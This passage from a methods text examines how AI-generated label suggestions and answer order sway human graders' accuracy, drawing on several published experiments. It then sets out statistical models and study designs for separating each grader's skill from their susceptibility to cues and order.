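A suggested label influences a grader more directly than the name of a source does, because it is a possible answer to the question the grader was asked. Many projects now use pre-annotation, in which an AI model labels every item and people only check the labels. The accuracy of the checked labels depends on both the quality of the suggestions and the person checking them.

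### Accepted errors and needless changes

A grader who checks suggestions can go wrong in two ways. An accepted error is a wrong suggestion that the grader lets through, and a needless change is a right suggestion that the grader rejects. Let a be the share of suggestions that are right, u the share of wrong suggestions that the grader accepts, and o the share of right ones that the grader rejects. If the task is only to say whether each suggestion is right, then

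accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × (1 − u).

If the grader must also supply the correct label, the second term is multiplied by the chance that the replacement is right. The first two graders in the table are the lenient and strict ones from the signal detection example, and the other two never read the items.

| Grader | Needless changes | Accepted errors | Accuracy, 90% of suggestions right | Accuracy, 50% right |
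|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards accepting | 10% | 30% | 88% | 80% |
| Leans towards rejecting | 30% | 10% | 72% | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

When nine suggestions in ten are right, a grader who accepts everything without reading gets the best score. This grader never changes a correct suggestion, and one who rejects everything never accepts a wrong one, so measuring only one kind of mistake makes one of them look perfect. With both error rates, a researcher can see that the two graders have the same d' and differ only in their tendency to accept or reject.

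### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both rates in a randomised experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables, and they had expert labels to check the answers against. They varied three things, which made eight groups:

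- Workers who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or did not.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

The other seven tables were the same for everyone but appeared in random order. Four came with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. Only these seven tables counted towards the results.

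Requiring workers to enter the correct figure made them reject fewer suggestions, so they accepted more errors but made fewer needless changes. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task. The difference was small to begin with, and the requirement may have lengthened the task, so adjusting for time could have hidden part of its effect.

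Beck and colleagues think workers were avoiding the extra effort of rejecting a suggestion. Some workers may also have looked for the correct figure and found that the suggestion was right, but that would explain only the fall in needless changes.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how many suggestions are wrong. Suppose the requirement cuts needless changes by 8 points and raises accepted errors by 3. Accuracy then rises by 1.7 points if four suggestions in seven are wrong, as here, and by 6.9 points if one in ten is wrong. It falls by 1.9 points if nine in ten are wrong.

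Three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how workers treated the later ones. Workers who hadn't noticed the early errors would have had no reason to become suspicious. The bonus had no clear effect either, perhaps because it was small and few people expected to win it.

The researchers had also surveyed people's attitudes to AI a week before the task. Only 1,230 of them went on to check the tables, so attitudes were known for 44% of the workers. Workers with more favourable views of AI accepted more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. According to the paper, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance.

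The experiment did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the workers may explain the difference. For example, people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements might score as favourable to AI and also accept more suggestions. The task also favoured sceptics because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Sceptics made more needless changes, which would have lowered their accuracy more if most suggestions had been right.

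Workers rejected 82% of suggested figures with a spelling mistake, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions. One correct suggestion took specialist knowledge to recognise, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Only three suggestions in the scored tables were correct, so one like this can add 26 percentage points to the needless-change rate.

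Workers who accepted figures that broke a definition might have chosen the same figures without a suggestion. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors the suggestions caused. It also can't rank individual workers, because each saw only four wrong suggestions in the scored part, and accepting one more raises a worker's accepted-error rate by 25 percentage points.

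### How suggestions shift the labels

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues did include people who worked without suggestions. The 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations, mostly of quotes from conversations in New York about Covid. They could apply any of 20 labels to a quote. Each worker saw either no suggestions, a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list described as coming from AI, or an interface with the suggested labels already highlighted. GPT-4 supplied most of the suggestions, and Llama 3.1 supplied them for one additional group.

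The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the workers also applied, depending on how many of the five people who read a quote had to agree.

| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting doesn't remove the effect of a shared suggestion and can magnify it. If five people each independently apply a label with a probability of 45%, that label wins a majority 41% of the time. At 70%, it wins 84% of the time. Raising each person's rate by about 25 points can therefore double the majority labels' overlap with the model.

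The suggestions also changed how common each label was. Without them, the majority applied "basing decisions on data", a reason for getting vaccinated, to 4 of the 200 quotes. With the plain list of suggestions, the majority applied it to 19, making it as common as the label for wanting to get back to normal. A social scientist counting people's reasons could have drawn a different conclusion from the same conversations.

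As described earlier, GPT-4's F1 score rose from .47 to .79. Llama's rose similarly, from .44 against the unaided workers to .79 against people who had seen its suggestions. For one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82.

These figures don't show that the assisted labels were worse, because there were no expert labels to compare them with. Unaided workers agreed only weakly to moderately on this task, and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they would otherwise have overlooked. Workers with suggestions generally felt that they understood the task better, but they could have felt this whether or not their labels improved. They also spent longer on each quote, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions compared with 54 seconds without, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

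### When measured accuracy rises

An earlier experiment by a different team did have expert labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 21 students into three groups. The students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against Covid, or were unrelated to them. A language model trained on expert-labelled tweets suggested the labels. For the third group, the researchers retrained the model on each student's own labels during the second half of the work. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two graders.

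| Group | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 71% |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 0.78 | 91% |
| Suggestions from a retrained model | 0.65 | 83% |

We can infer little about the students' judgement from the 20-point gain in accuracy. The team measured accuracy on 60 control tweets per student, taken from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets it had used to build the model. The fixed model's suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of these control tweets, but the model was right on only 68% of the tweets held out of its training.

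A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97% on the control tweets, six points above the group's average. One student in the third group seems to have done almost that, spending less than a second on each tweet. The team discarded this student's labels, although on accuracy alone the student would probably have been among the best in the group.

Because 97% of the suggestions were correct, each student in the second group saw only about two wrong ones among the control tweets, far too few to estimate how readily the students accepted errors. By the formula above, they needlessly changed between 6% and 9% of the correct suggestions. Over all the tweets, the group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. The team took this as a sign that the students stayed critical, but a steady acceptance rate doesn't show whether the suggestions they rejected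 were wrong. The higher agreement isn't independent evidence of quality either, because the students saw the same suggestions.

The suggestions may still have helped with ordinary tweets. Models trained on labels from the two assisted groups predicted the experts' labels at least as well as a model trained on the unassisted group's labels. But the suggestions came from those experts' labels, so the test favoured the assisted groups.

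### Judging before or after seeing the suggestion

Researchers can also ask graders to record an answer first, then show them the suggestion and let them revise. The first answer measures the grader's skill without that suggestion, and the change from first to second answer measures their response to it. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised answer − first answer) / (suggested answer − first answer).

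It is 0 for someone who ignores the suggestion and 1 for someone who adopts it.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, compared showing people a suggestion from the start with showing it after they had judged for themselves. They asked 531 crowdworkers to estimate the chance that offenders would be rearrested within three years, and to predict yes or no. For 25 of the offenders, the workers also saw an estimate from a statistical tool that was right about 66% of the time. The study randomly assigned 260 workers to see the tool's estimate from the start and 271 to judge before seeing it.

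| Answers | Average distance from the tool's estimate | Accuracy of yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first, before seeing the tool's estimate | 18.8 points | 56.7% |
| Judged first, after revising | 13.3 points | 57.6% |
| Saw the tool's estimate from the start | 16.1 points | 57.4% |

People who judged before seeing the tool's estimate ended up closer to it than people who saw it from the start, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Accuracy was practically the same in both groups, and so was the share of yes-or-no predictions that contradicted the tool (34.6%).

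When people revised their answers after seeing the tool's estimate, they moved 5.5 points closer to it (18.8 − 13.3). Seeing the estimate from the start brought people only 2.7 points closer to it than unaided judgement (18.8 − 16.1). Revisions would therefore overstate the tool's influence on people who see it from the start. People may take a request for a second answer as a hint that they should change the first.

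Some revisions were probably noise. People changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, and nearly a third of these changes went against the tool's prediction. A group asked to reconsider without seeing the tool's estimate would have shown how often people change their predictions anyway.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that some people are more easily swayed by a suggestion than others. The average weight of advice was 37%, but 17 of the 271 people always adopted the tool's estimate, 19 never revised their own, and 29 always settled halfway between the two. Patterns this regular over 25 cases are very unlikely to be chance.

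*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite effect of order among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's results with the image, and eight gave their own answers before seeing the results. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results with the image reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first (p = 0.07).

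Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, the corresponding rates were 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice.

Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start and 90% for those who judged first. These figures mean little, because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. They also mask opposite effects. On the findings where experts were expected to disagree least, radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start were more accurate than those who judged first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

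The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that level gives another way to estimate the influence of a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above it. For those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. These radiologists rarely revised their answers, so most of their 15-point rise must come from the X-rays themselves. Subtracting that rise from the other group's 28 points leaves about 13 points for the flag.

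The two experiments may disagree for several reasons. The radiologists were experts who may have trusted their own reading more. They could also leave their first answers unchanged, while people in the rearrest experiment had to answer both questions again. With groups of 11 and 8, chance could matter too.

Answers that graders give before seeing an item's suggestion provide an estimate of skill that the suggestion can't have influenced, although suggestions for earlier items may have. They can't show how the same person would respond if the suggestion came first, because committing to an answer seems to change how people use the suggestion. To measure that response, a project needs some trials in which graders see the suggestion from the start.

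*A colleague's verdict.* Survey organisations sometimes use dependent verification, in which a second coder checks the category a first coder gave to a survey answer. Beck and colleagues based their emissions experiment on principles developed for this practice, but they attributed every suggestion to AI. The closest evidence on whether the source matters comes from Schroeder and colleagues, whose workers found suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the list mentioned AI. Neither group believed that the suggestions came from a colleague, so a colleague's verdict might have a stronger or weaker effect.

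### Planted errors

The suggestions that graders see in ordinary work are a poor test of how easily wrong suggestions sway them. Wrong suggestions may be rare, and they tend to occur on hard items, where the grader might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can avoid these problems by planting errors, or deliberately attaching wrong suggestions to items whose correct labels they know.

In the emissions experiment, every worker saw the same suggestion for each of the seven scored tables. If many workers accepted an error, either the suggestion was persuasive or the table was hard. A balanced design separates the two by showing each item with a correct suggestion to half the graders and a wrong one to the other half. Each grader also gets the same number and kinds of wrong suggestions. Otherwise, a grader whose planted errors were all swapped digits would look much more alert than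 one whose planted errors broke a definition.

The grader in the earlier example is 75% accurate alone and follows the suggestion on a random half of the items. This grader is right 87.5% of the time after a right suggestion and 37.5% of the time after a wrong one. The 50-point difference equals the share of items on which the grader follows the suggestion. After a wrong suggestion, every correct answer comes from the half that the grader judged alone, so unaided accuracy is 37.5% / 0.5 = 75%.

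This calculation recovers both skill and susceptibility, but it assumes that the grader is equally likely to follow a suggestion on every item. People probably follow suggestions more often when they are unsure. If so, the items they judge alone are the easier ones, and the calculation overestimates their skill. Withholding suggestions on a random subset of items gives a direct check on the skill estimate.

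The design needs a fair number of wrong suggestions. Distinguishing a grader who follows half the suggestions from one who follows 30%, at two standard errors, would require showing each grader about 75 right and 75 wrong suggestions. If only 5% of a project's ordinary suggestions were wrong, collecting 75 wrong ones would take 1,500 items.

Graders who meet so many errors may become more careful than in ordinary work. The evidence is mildly reassuring. Three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect in the emissions experiment. In the rearrest experiment, a software fault meant that some people saw all the cases the tool got right before any it got wrong. Their estimates differed from the tool's by 17.5 points on average, compared with 16 for people who saw a similar mix in random order. But these people got no feedback on the cases where they saw the tool's estimates, so they may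 never have noticed its mistakes. Obvious planted errors could make graders much warier.

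## Estimating skill and presentation effects in one study

A planted-error study estimates how readily a grader follows suggestions. The grader may also favour the first answer, and some items are hard regardless of what is shown with them. One statistical model can estimate all three effects together, provided the study varies answer order and suggestions independently.

### A model for right and wrong labels

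Suppose graders choose the better of two answers, sometimes with a suggested choice on the screen. For grader j and item i,

log-odds of a correct label = α(j) − β(i) + [γ + g(j)] × x + [η + h(j)] × v.

- α(j) is the grader's skill, and β(i) is how much harder the item is than average.
- x is 1 if the better answer comes first and −1 if it comes second.
- γ is the average order effect, and g(j) is how far grader j departs from it.
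- v is 1 if the cue is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is no cue.
- η is the average cue effect, and h(j) is how far grader j departs from it.

Grader j's susceptibility to order is γ + g(j), and their susceptibility to cues is η + h(j). The model treats α(j), g(j) and h(j) as draws from a common distribution, usually normal, and estimates the spread of each term and the correlations between them.

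Grader A from the earlier examples has a skill of 1.0 and an order effect of 0.5. With a cue effect of 0.8 (also invented), A's accuracy on an average item would be as follows.

| Better answer | Right cue | No cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| Second | 79% | 62% | 43% |

As with order effects, cues change accuracy most when the grader is unsure. The previous section's planted-error calculation, however, assumed that graders follow cues equally often on every item.

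For yes-or-no tasks, a further term of the same form can measure each grader's lean towards "yes".

### A version for ratings

When graders give ratings, severity replaces skill. The equation adds presentation terms to the many-facet Rasch model:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(i) − ρ(j) − τ(k) + [γ + g(j)] × x + [η + h(j)] × v.

As before, θ(i), ρ(j) and τ(k) are quality, severity and threshold. The variable x is 1 for one screen layout and −1 for the other. The variable v is 1 if the suggested rating is above the reference rating, −1 if it is below, and 0 if the two match or there is no suggestion. If graders answer several questions about each output, the equation also needs a difficulty term for each question.

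Suppose quality is 0.5, severity and threshold are 0, and the cue effect is 0.5. The grader then chooses the higher of two neighbouring ratings 73% of the time after a high suggestion and 50% of the time after a low one.

Like other severity models, this one needs a slope for each grader to measure discrimination, and the slope can differ between presentations.

### Partial pooling

Many graders have too few labels for a separate fit. With ten trials in each order, a grader like A has a 13% chance of getting all ten right when the better answer comes first. That grader's separate estimate of the order effect would then be infinite.

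Partial pooling avoids this by combining each grader's own results with the average for the group. Roughly,

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²).

σ is the standard deviation of the true effects among graders, and s is the standard error of the grader's own estimate. Suppose the average order effect is 0.5, σ is 0.3, and two graders each have an estimate of 1.1 from their own labels. If one has 20 trials, w is 0.25 and the pooled estimate is 0.65. If the other has 400, w is 0.87 and the pooled estimate is 1.02.

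Pooling works less well when graders don't form a single group. In the rearrest experiment described earlier, some people always adopted the tool's estimate and others never did. A model that assumes a normal distribution would pull the estimates for both groups towards the middle, most strongly for people with few cases.

### Studies that fit parts of the model

No published study appears to have fitted the whole model to people grading AI outputs. The closest template is *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for checking AI graders against people. In one of its models, graders vary in how they respond to the length difference between two answers, and these responses come from a common distribution. Replacing the length difference with x or v gives the grader-specific terms above. All of the paper's examples use simulated data.

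Two studies of human judgement include some of the terms needed to separate skill from presentation effects. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 programmers judged whether AI-written statements about code were correct. Its models of accuracy include terms for programmer ability, item difficulty and the quality of the accompanying comments. Measuring susceptibility would also require a term for how each programmer responds to those comments.

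*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect people's ratings of the logic of comments. Comments containing a fallacy received an average logic rating of 3.35 with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 in the control condition. The statistical model has a separate baseline for each person but assumes that the label affects everyone equally, so it estimates the label's average effect and not how susceptible each person is to it.

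Other recent models estimate order effects for LLM judges. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives each human rater an error table, as Dawid and Skene did, and each LLM judge an order effect, but it has no order term for human raters. In the paper's real dataset, people had scored summaries and the researchers converted the scores into comparisons, so people had no left or right answer to favour. *DIAL* (2026) estimates LLM judges' order effects separately from their alignment with human preferences.

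In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate each LLM judge's position effect and its skill, measured as "sensitivity", which here means how strongly its choices respond to differences in quality, not d'. They prove that leaving position out of the model lowers the estimated sensitivity, even if every pair appears in both orders. For answers of nearly equal quality, the omission multiplies the estimate by about 1 − D², where D is the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks the first answer minus the share on which it picks the second.

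The same thing would happen with graders A and C from the earlier example, who both have a skill of 1.0 but have order effects of 0.5 and 1.5. Their accuracies with balanced order, 72.0% and 65.1%, correspond to log-odds of 0.94 and 0.62, so a model without an order term would make C look much less skilled than A.

In a test on separate prompts, including position raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of 15 LLM judges, by about as much as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues had to exclude three other judges because each had at least one estimate of zero. One of these picked the first answer in over 99% of judgements on pairs it saw in both orders. Such judgements contain almost no information about the judge's skill, so including position can't recover it.

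In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an LLM judge's preference score as a multiple of the human preference score plus the effects of features such as length and formatting. Across six judges and two datasets, LLMs favoured shorter answers more than people did. The model has no terms for individual human graders. The paper describes its adjusted LLM scores as free of position bias "relative to humans", so any bias the people had would remain.

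### Designing the study

The researcher needs reference labels before grading starts, because they determine which answer counts as better and which cues are wrong.

1. Experts label the items without seeing any cues, and see each pair in both orders.
2. The researcher divides the items into overlapping batches, so that several graders judge each item and shared items link all the graders.
3. Each grader sees the better answer first on a random half of the items.
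4. Each grader gets a right cue on a random third of the items, a wrong cue on another third and no cue on the rest, with both orders equally common in each third.
5. Across graders, each item appears equally often in every combination of order and cue.
6. Each grader sees the items in a different random sequence.
7. Some items return in a later session, half of them in the same presentation and half with the order reversed.

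With 240 trials per grader, each of the six combinations would have 40. For a grader like A, the standard errors would be about 0.16 for skill, 0.15 for the order effect and 0.19 for the cue effect, assuming the item difficulties are known.

Leaving out part of the design makes some quantities impossible to separate.

| Missing element | What becomes inseparable |
|---|---|
| Reference labels made without cues | Skill and agreement with the cue |
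| Random assignment | The presentation effect and differences between the items that received each presentation |
| Several presentations per grader | Skill and susceptibility |
| Several presentations per item | Item difficulty and the presentation effect |
| Overlapping items | Skill and the difficulty of the grader's batch |
| Trials without cues | Unaided skill and any general effect of having a cue on the screen |
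| Planted wrong cues | Following the cue and reaching the same right answer alone |
| Spaced repeats | Random changes of mind and lasting disagreement about particular items |

Zhang and colleagues prove that both orders are necessary, because a single order reveals only the sum of preference and bias.

They also prove that forced choices can't show how often two answers are effectively tied, so it helps to give the experts who make the reference labels a "no difference" option. Pairs that the experts call equal can't be used to measure a grader's accuracy, but they show directly whether the grader leans towards the first answer.

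Mistakes in the reference labels affect the skill estimate more than the estimated order effect. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, A's estimated skill would fall from 1.0 to about 0.77, while the estimated order effect would fall only from 0.50 to 0.46. Mistakes that follow the cues would be worse, because a grader who accepted the same wrong cues would appear skilled.

### How many trials each grader needs

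Suppose A judges 100 pairs of known difficulty without cues, 50 in each order. A is right 81.8% of the time in one order and 62.2% in the other. The variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1 / [n × p × (1 − p)], which is 0.134 for the first order and 0.085 for the second. The order effect is half the difference between the two log-odds, so its variance is (0.134 + 0.085) / 4 = 0.055 and its standard error is 0.23.

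Whether this is precise enough depends on how much graders differ. If their true order effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability of one grader's estimate is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.055) = 0.62, meaning that 62% of the variance between graders' estimates comes from real differences.

| Balanced trials per grader | Standard error of the order effect | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
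| 50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 240 trials. If the true standard deviation were only 0.15, even 400 trials would give a reliability of 0.62. Estimating item difficulty in the same study would make these figures somewhat worse.

Estimating the average order effect takes far fewer trials per person. Fifty graders with 20 trials each would estimate it with a standard error of 0.09, so an effect of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Ten graders with 100 trials each would make the same number of judgements, but the standard error would be 0.12, because the average effect among ten people is more likely to be far from the population average.

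Showing that graders differ at all takes more data. With 50 graders and 100 trials each, the estimated variance between graders would be 0.09, with a standard error of 0.03. With 20 trials each, the standard error would be 0.07, and a study could easily miss the differences. At 20 trials each, the study would need about 130 graders for the estimate to be two standard errors above zero.

Some projects already collect enough judgements per person to estimate each annotator's lean towards one side fairly well. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated video, collected 2,696 votes from seven annotators, an average of 385 each, and randomised left and right for each pair. But seven people are too few to estimate how much annotators in general differ.

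Showing that a grader is not susceptible is harder still. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating an effect as negligible if its whole 95% interval lies between about −0.18 and 0.18 logits. For one grader with a skill of 1.0, it would take about 2,400 trials to meet this standard for the gap between the two orders, which is twice the order effect, even if the estimated gap were exactly zero.

### Reporting the results

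Skill in logits is hard to interpret, so a study should also report each grader's standardised accuracy. This is the accuracy the model predicts for the grader on a common set of items, with both orders weighted equally and no cues. On items of average difficulty, A's would be 72.0% and C's 65.1%, however often each saw the better answer first.

Standardised accuracy and α(j) can rank graders differently, as they do here. If a project will show each pair once and use the labels as they are, standardised accuracy is the better guide, because C's strong lean will cause more mistakes. If it will show each pair to the same grader in both orders and correct for the lean, α(j) matters more.

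Reports should also specify which items the accuracy refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The report, published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, applies mixed models like those in this section to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. The distinction also applies to human graders, though the report doesn't study them. Suppose a grader is right 94% of the time on half of the items and 50% on the other half. After 100 items, the standard error is 3.9 points for accuracy on those items and 4.5 points for accuracy on similar ones.

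Two graders can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes LLMs that averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on one task, while their results varied less between questions on the other. The spaced repeats would reveal such differences in human graders. A grader who always misses the same kind of item may need training, while one who errs unpredictably may need more time.

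The average presentation effect is easiest to understand in percentage points. An order effect of 0.5 makes a grader with a skill of 1.0 about 20 points more accurate when the better answer comes first than when it comes second. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 95% of graders will have effects between −0.1 and 1.1. For graders with a skill of 1.0, the gap between the two orders would range from −4 to 42 points. The average alone would not show this variation.

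The correlation between skill and susceptibility shows whether choosing skilled graders also reduces presentation effects. The joint model can estimate this correlation directly. Correlating separate estimates of each grader's skill and susceptibility would be misleading, because both estimates are noisy and their errors are related. Suppose the true correlation is −0.5 and skill has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 trials per grader, the separate estimates would have a correlation of only about −0.3. Even the joint model's estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.2 with 50 graders.

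The correlation also depends on whether the order effect is measured in logits or percentage points. An order effect of 0.5 logits makes a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy for a grader with a skill of 1.0 and 11 points for one with a skill of 2.0. Skilled graders can therefore lose fewer correct answers to a bad presentation even if the effect on them is just as large in logits.

Dubois and colleagues simulate grades from the fitted model, remove each grader's average severity and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. A study could remove the order and cue effects in the same way and report how much they raise or lower agreement.

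### Checking the model

Before collecting data, a researcher can simulate labels with known skills and effects, using the planned number of graders and trials, and check whether the statistical model recovers the known values. In such simulations, Liu and colleagues' 95% intervals for comparisons between AI models contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time.

After fitting the model to the real data, the researcher can use it to simulate new labels and compare them with the observed ones, as Han and colleagues did. In a study of presentation, the comparison should include how often each grader picked the first answer and how often each followed right and wrong cues. If more graders follow every cue in the real data than in the simulations, the normal distribution for h(j) is probably wrong.

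Comparing predictions for held-out labels can show whether the grader-specific terms improve the model. Dubois and colleagues caution that a model can predict better even when its parameters are not clearly different from zero, so the researcher should also check the parameters' intervals. To test how well the model would work for new graders, the researcher should hold out all of a grader's labels at once, because otherwise the model can learn about that grader from the remaining labels.

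The model also assumes that order and cues act independently on the logit scale and that neither effect depends on the item. Extra terms can test these assumptions. For example, x can be multiplied by an indicator that is 1 when any cue is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The coefficient on this product shows whether a cue weakens annotators' tendency to choose the first answer.

*Carry-over between trials.* Noticing a wrong cue may make a grader more cautious on the next item. Suppose each wrong cue halves the effect of the next cue, from 0.8 to 0.4. The average effect would then be 0.67 in a study where a third of the trials have wrong cues, but 0.78 in ordinary work where 5% do, so the study would underestimate susceptibility in ordinary work.

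To detect this, the model can let the cue effect depend on whether the previous cue was wrong. The comparison is fair because the sequence is random, so the previous cue is unrelated to the current item. Longer-lasting caution would show up as a cue effect that shrinks over the session. Starting some graders on a block of trials without cues also gives an estimate of skill that earlier cues can't have influenced.

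### Logs without random assignment

Many projects have thousands of labels but never randomised the presentation. What they can learn from those labels depends partly on what else they recorded. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a log that includes the participant, item, condition, place in the sequence, response time, judgement and time of submission. A study of order and cues would also need to record which answer was on which side, which cue appeared and which version of the instructions was used. If a project never stored the order, no model can recover each grader's order effect from accuracy alone.

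Sometimes the software shuffled the answers without anyone planning an experiment. If it did so at random, the better answer should come first about half the time, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 trials. If the better answer came first 60% of the time, that would be strong evidence that the order depended on something other than chance, such as which AI model wrote each answer.

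Even when the shares are uneven, researchers can use the logs to compare graders more fairly. In the original example, A saw the better answer first in 80% of trials and B in 20%. Calculating accuracy separately for each order and then averaging the two gives 72.0% for both graders. This assumes that the items in the two orders were equally hard. The average is also less precise than in a balanced study. With 100 trials, A's standard error would be 5.8 points instead of 4.4.

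If some items were shown in only one order, the most informative items are those shown in both orders to different graders. A statistical model with terms for graders and items uses those items to estimate the order effect. If the newer AI model's answer was always on the left, no pair appeared in both orders, and the effect of position can't be separated from a preference for the newer model's answers.

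The effect of cues is harder to estimate because AI models tend to make mistakes on hard items. Suppose graders ignore the cues. They might still be right 80% of the time when the cue is right and 60% when it is wrong, just because the second group of items is harder. A naive comparison would make the cues appear to cause the 20-point gap. Labels of the same items from people who saw no cues would reveal the mistake.

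Changes to the interface can also help researchers estimate presentation effects. For example, if a project started showing suggestions on a certain date, researchers can compare labels of similar items from just before and just after. The items, graders or instructions may have changed at the same time, so a group that kept the old interface would provide a useful check.

Polo and colleagues describe their estimates from existing data as associations rather than causal effects because they did not control the features they studied. The same caution applies to presentation effects estimated from ordinary logs. An individual grader's susceptibility to a cue is especially hard to estimate, since graders may choose their own tasks or receive different kinds of items, and those differences can be mistaken for personal responses to the cue.

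Projects can improve on old logs by randomising a small share of new work. If the interface and the mix of items haven't changed, projects can use the average effect from the new trials to adjust the older labels. Estimating each grader's susceptibility would still take a few hundred randomised trials from that person.
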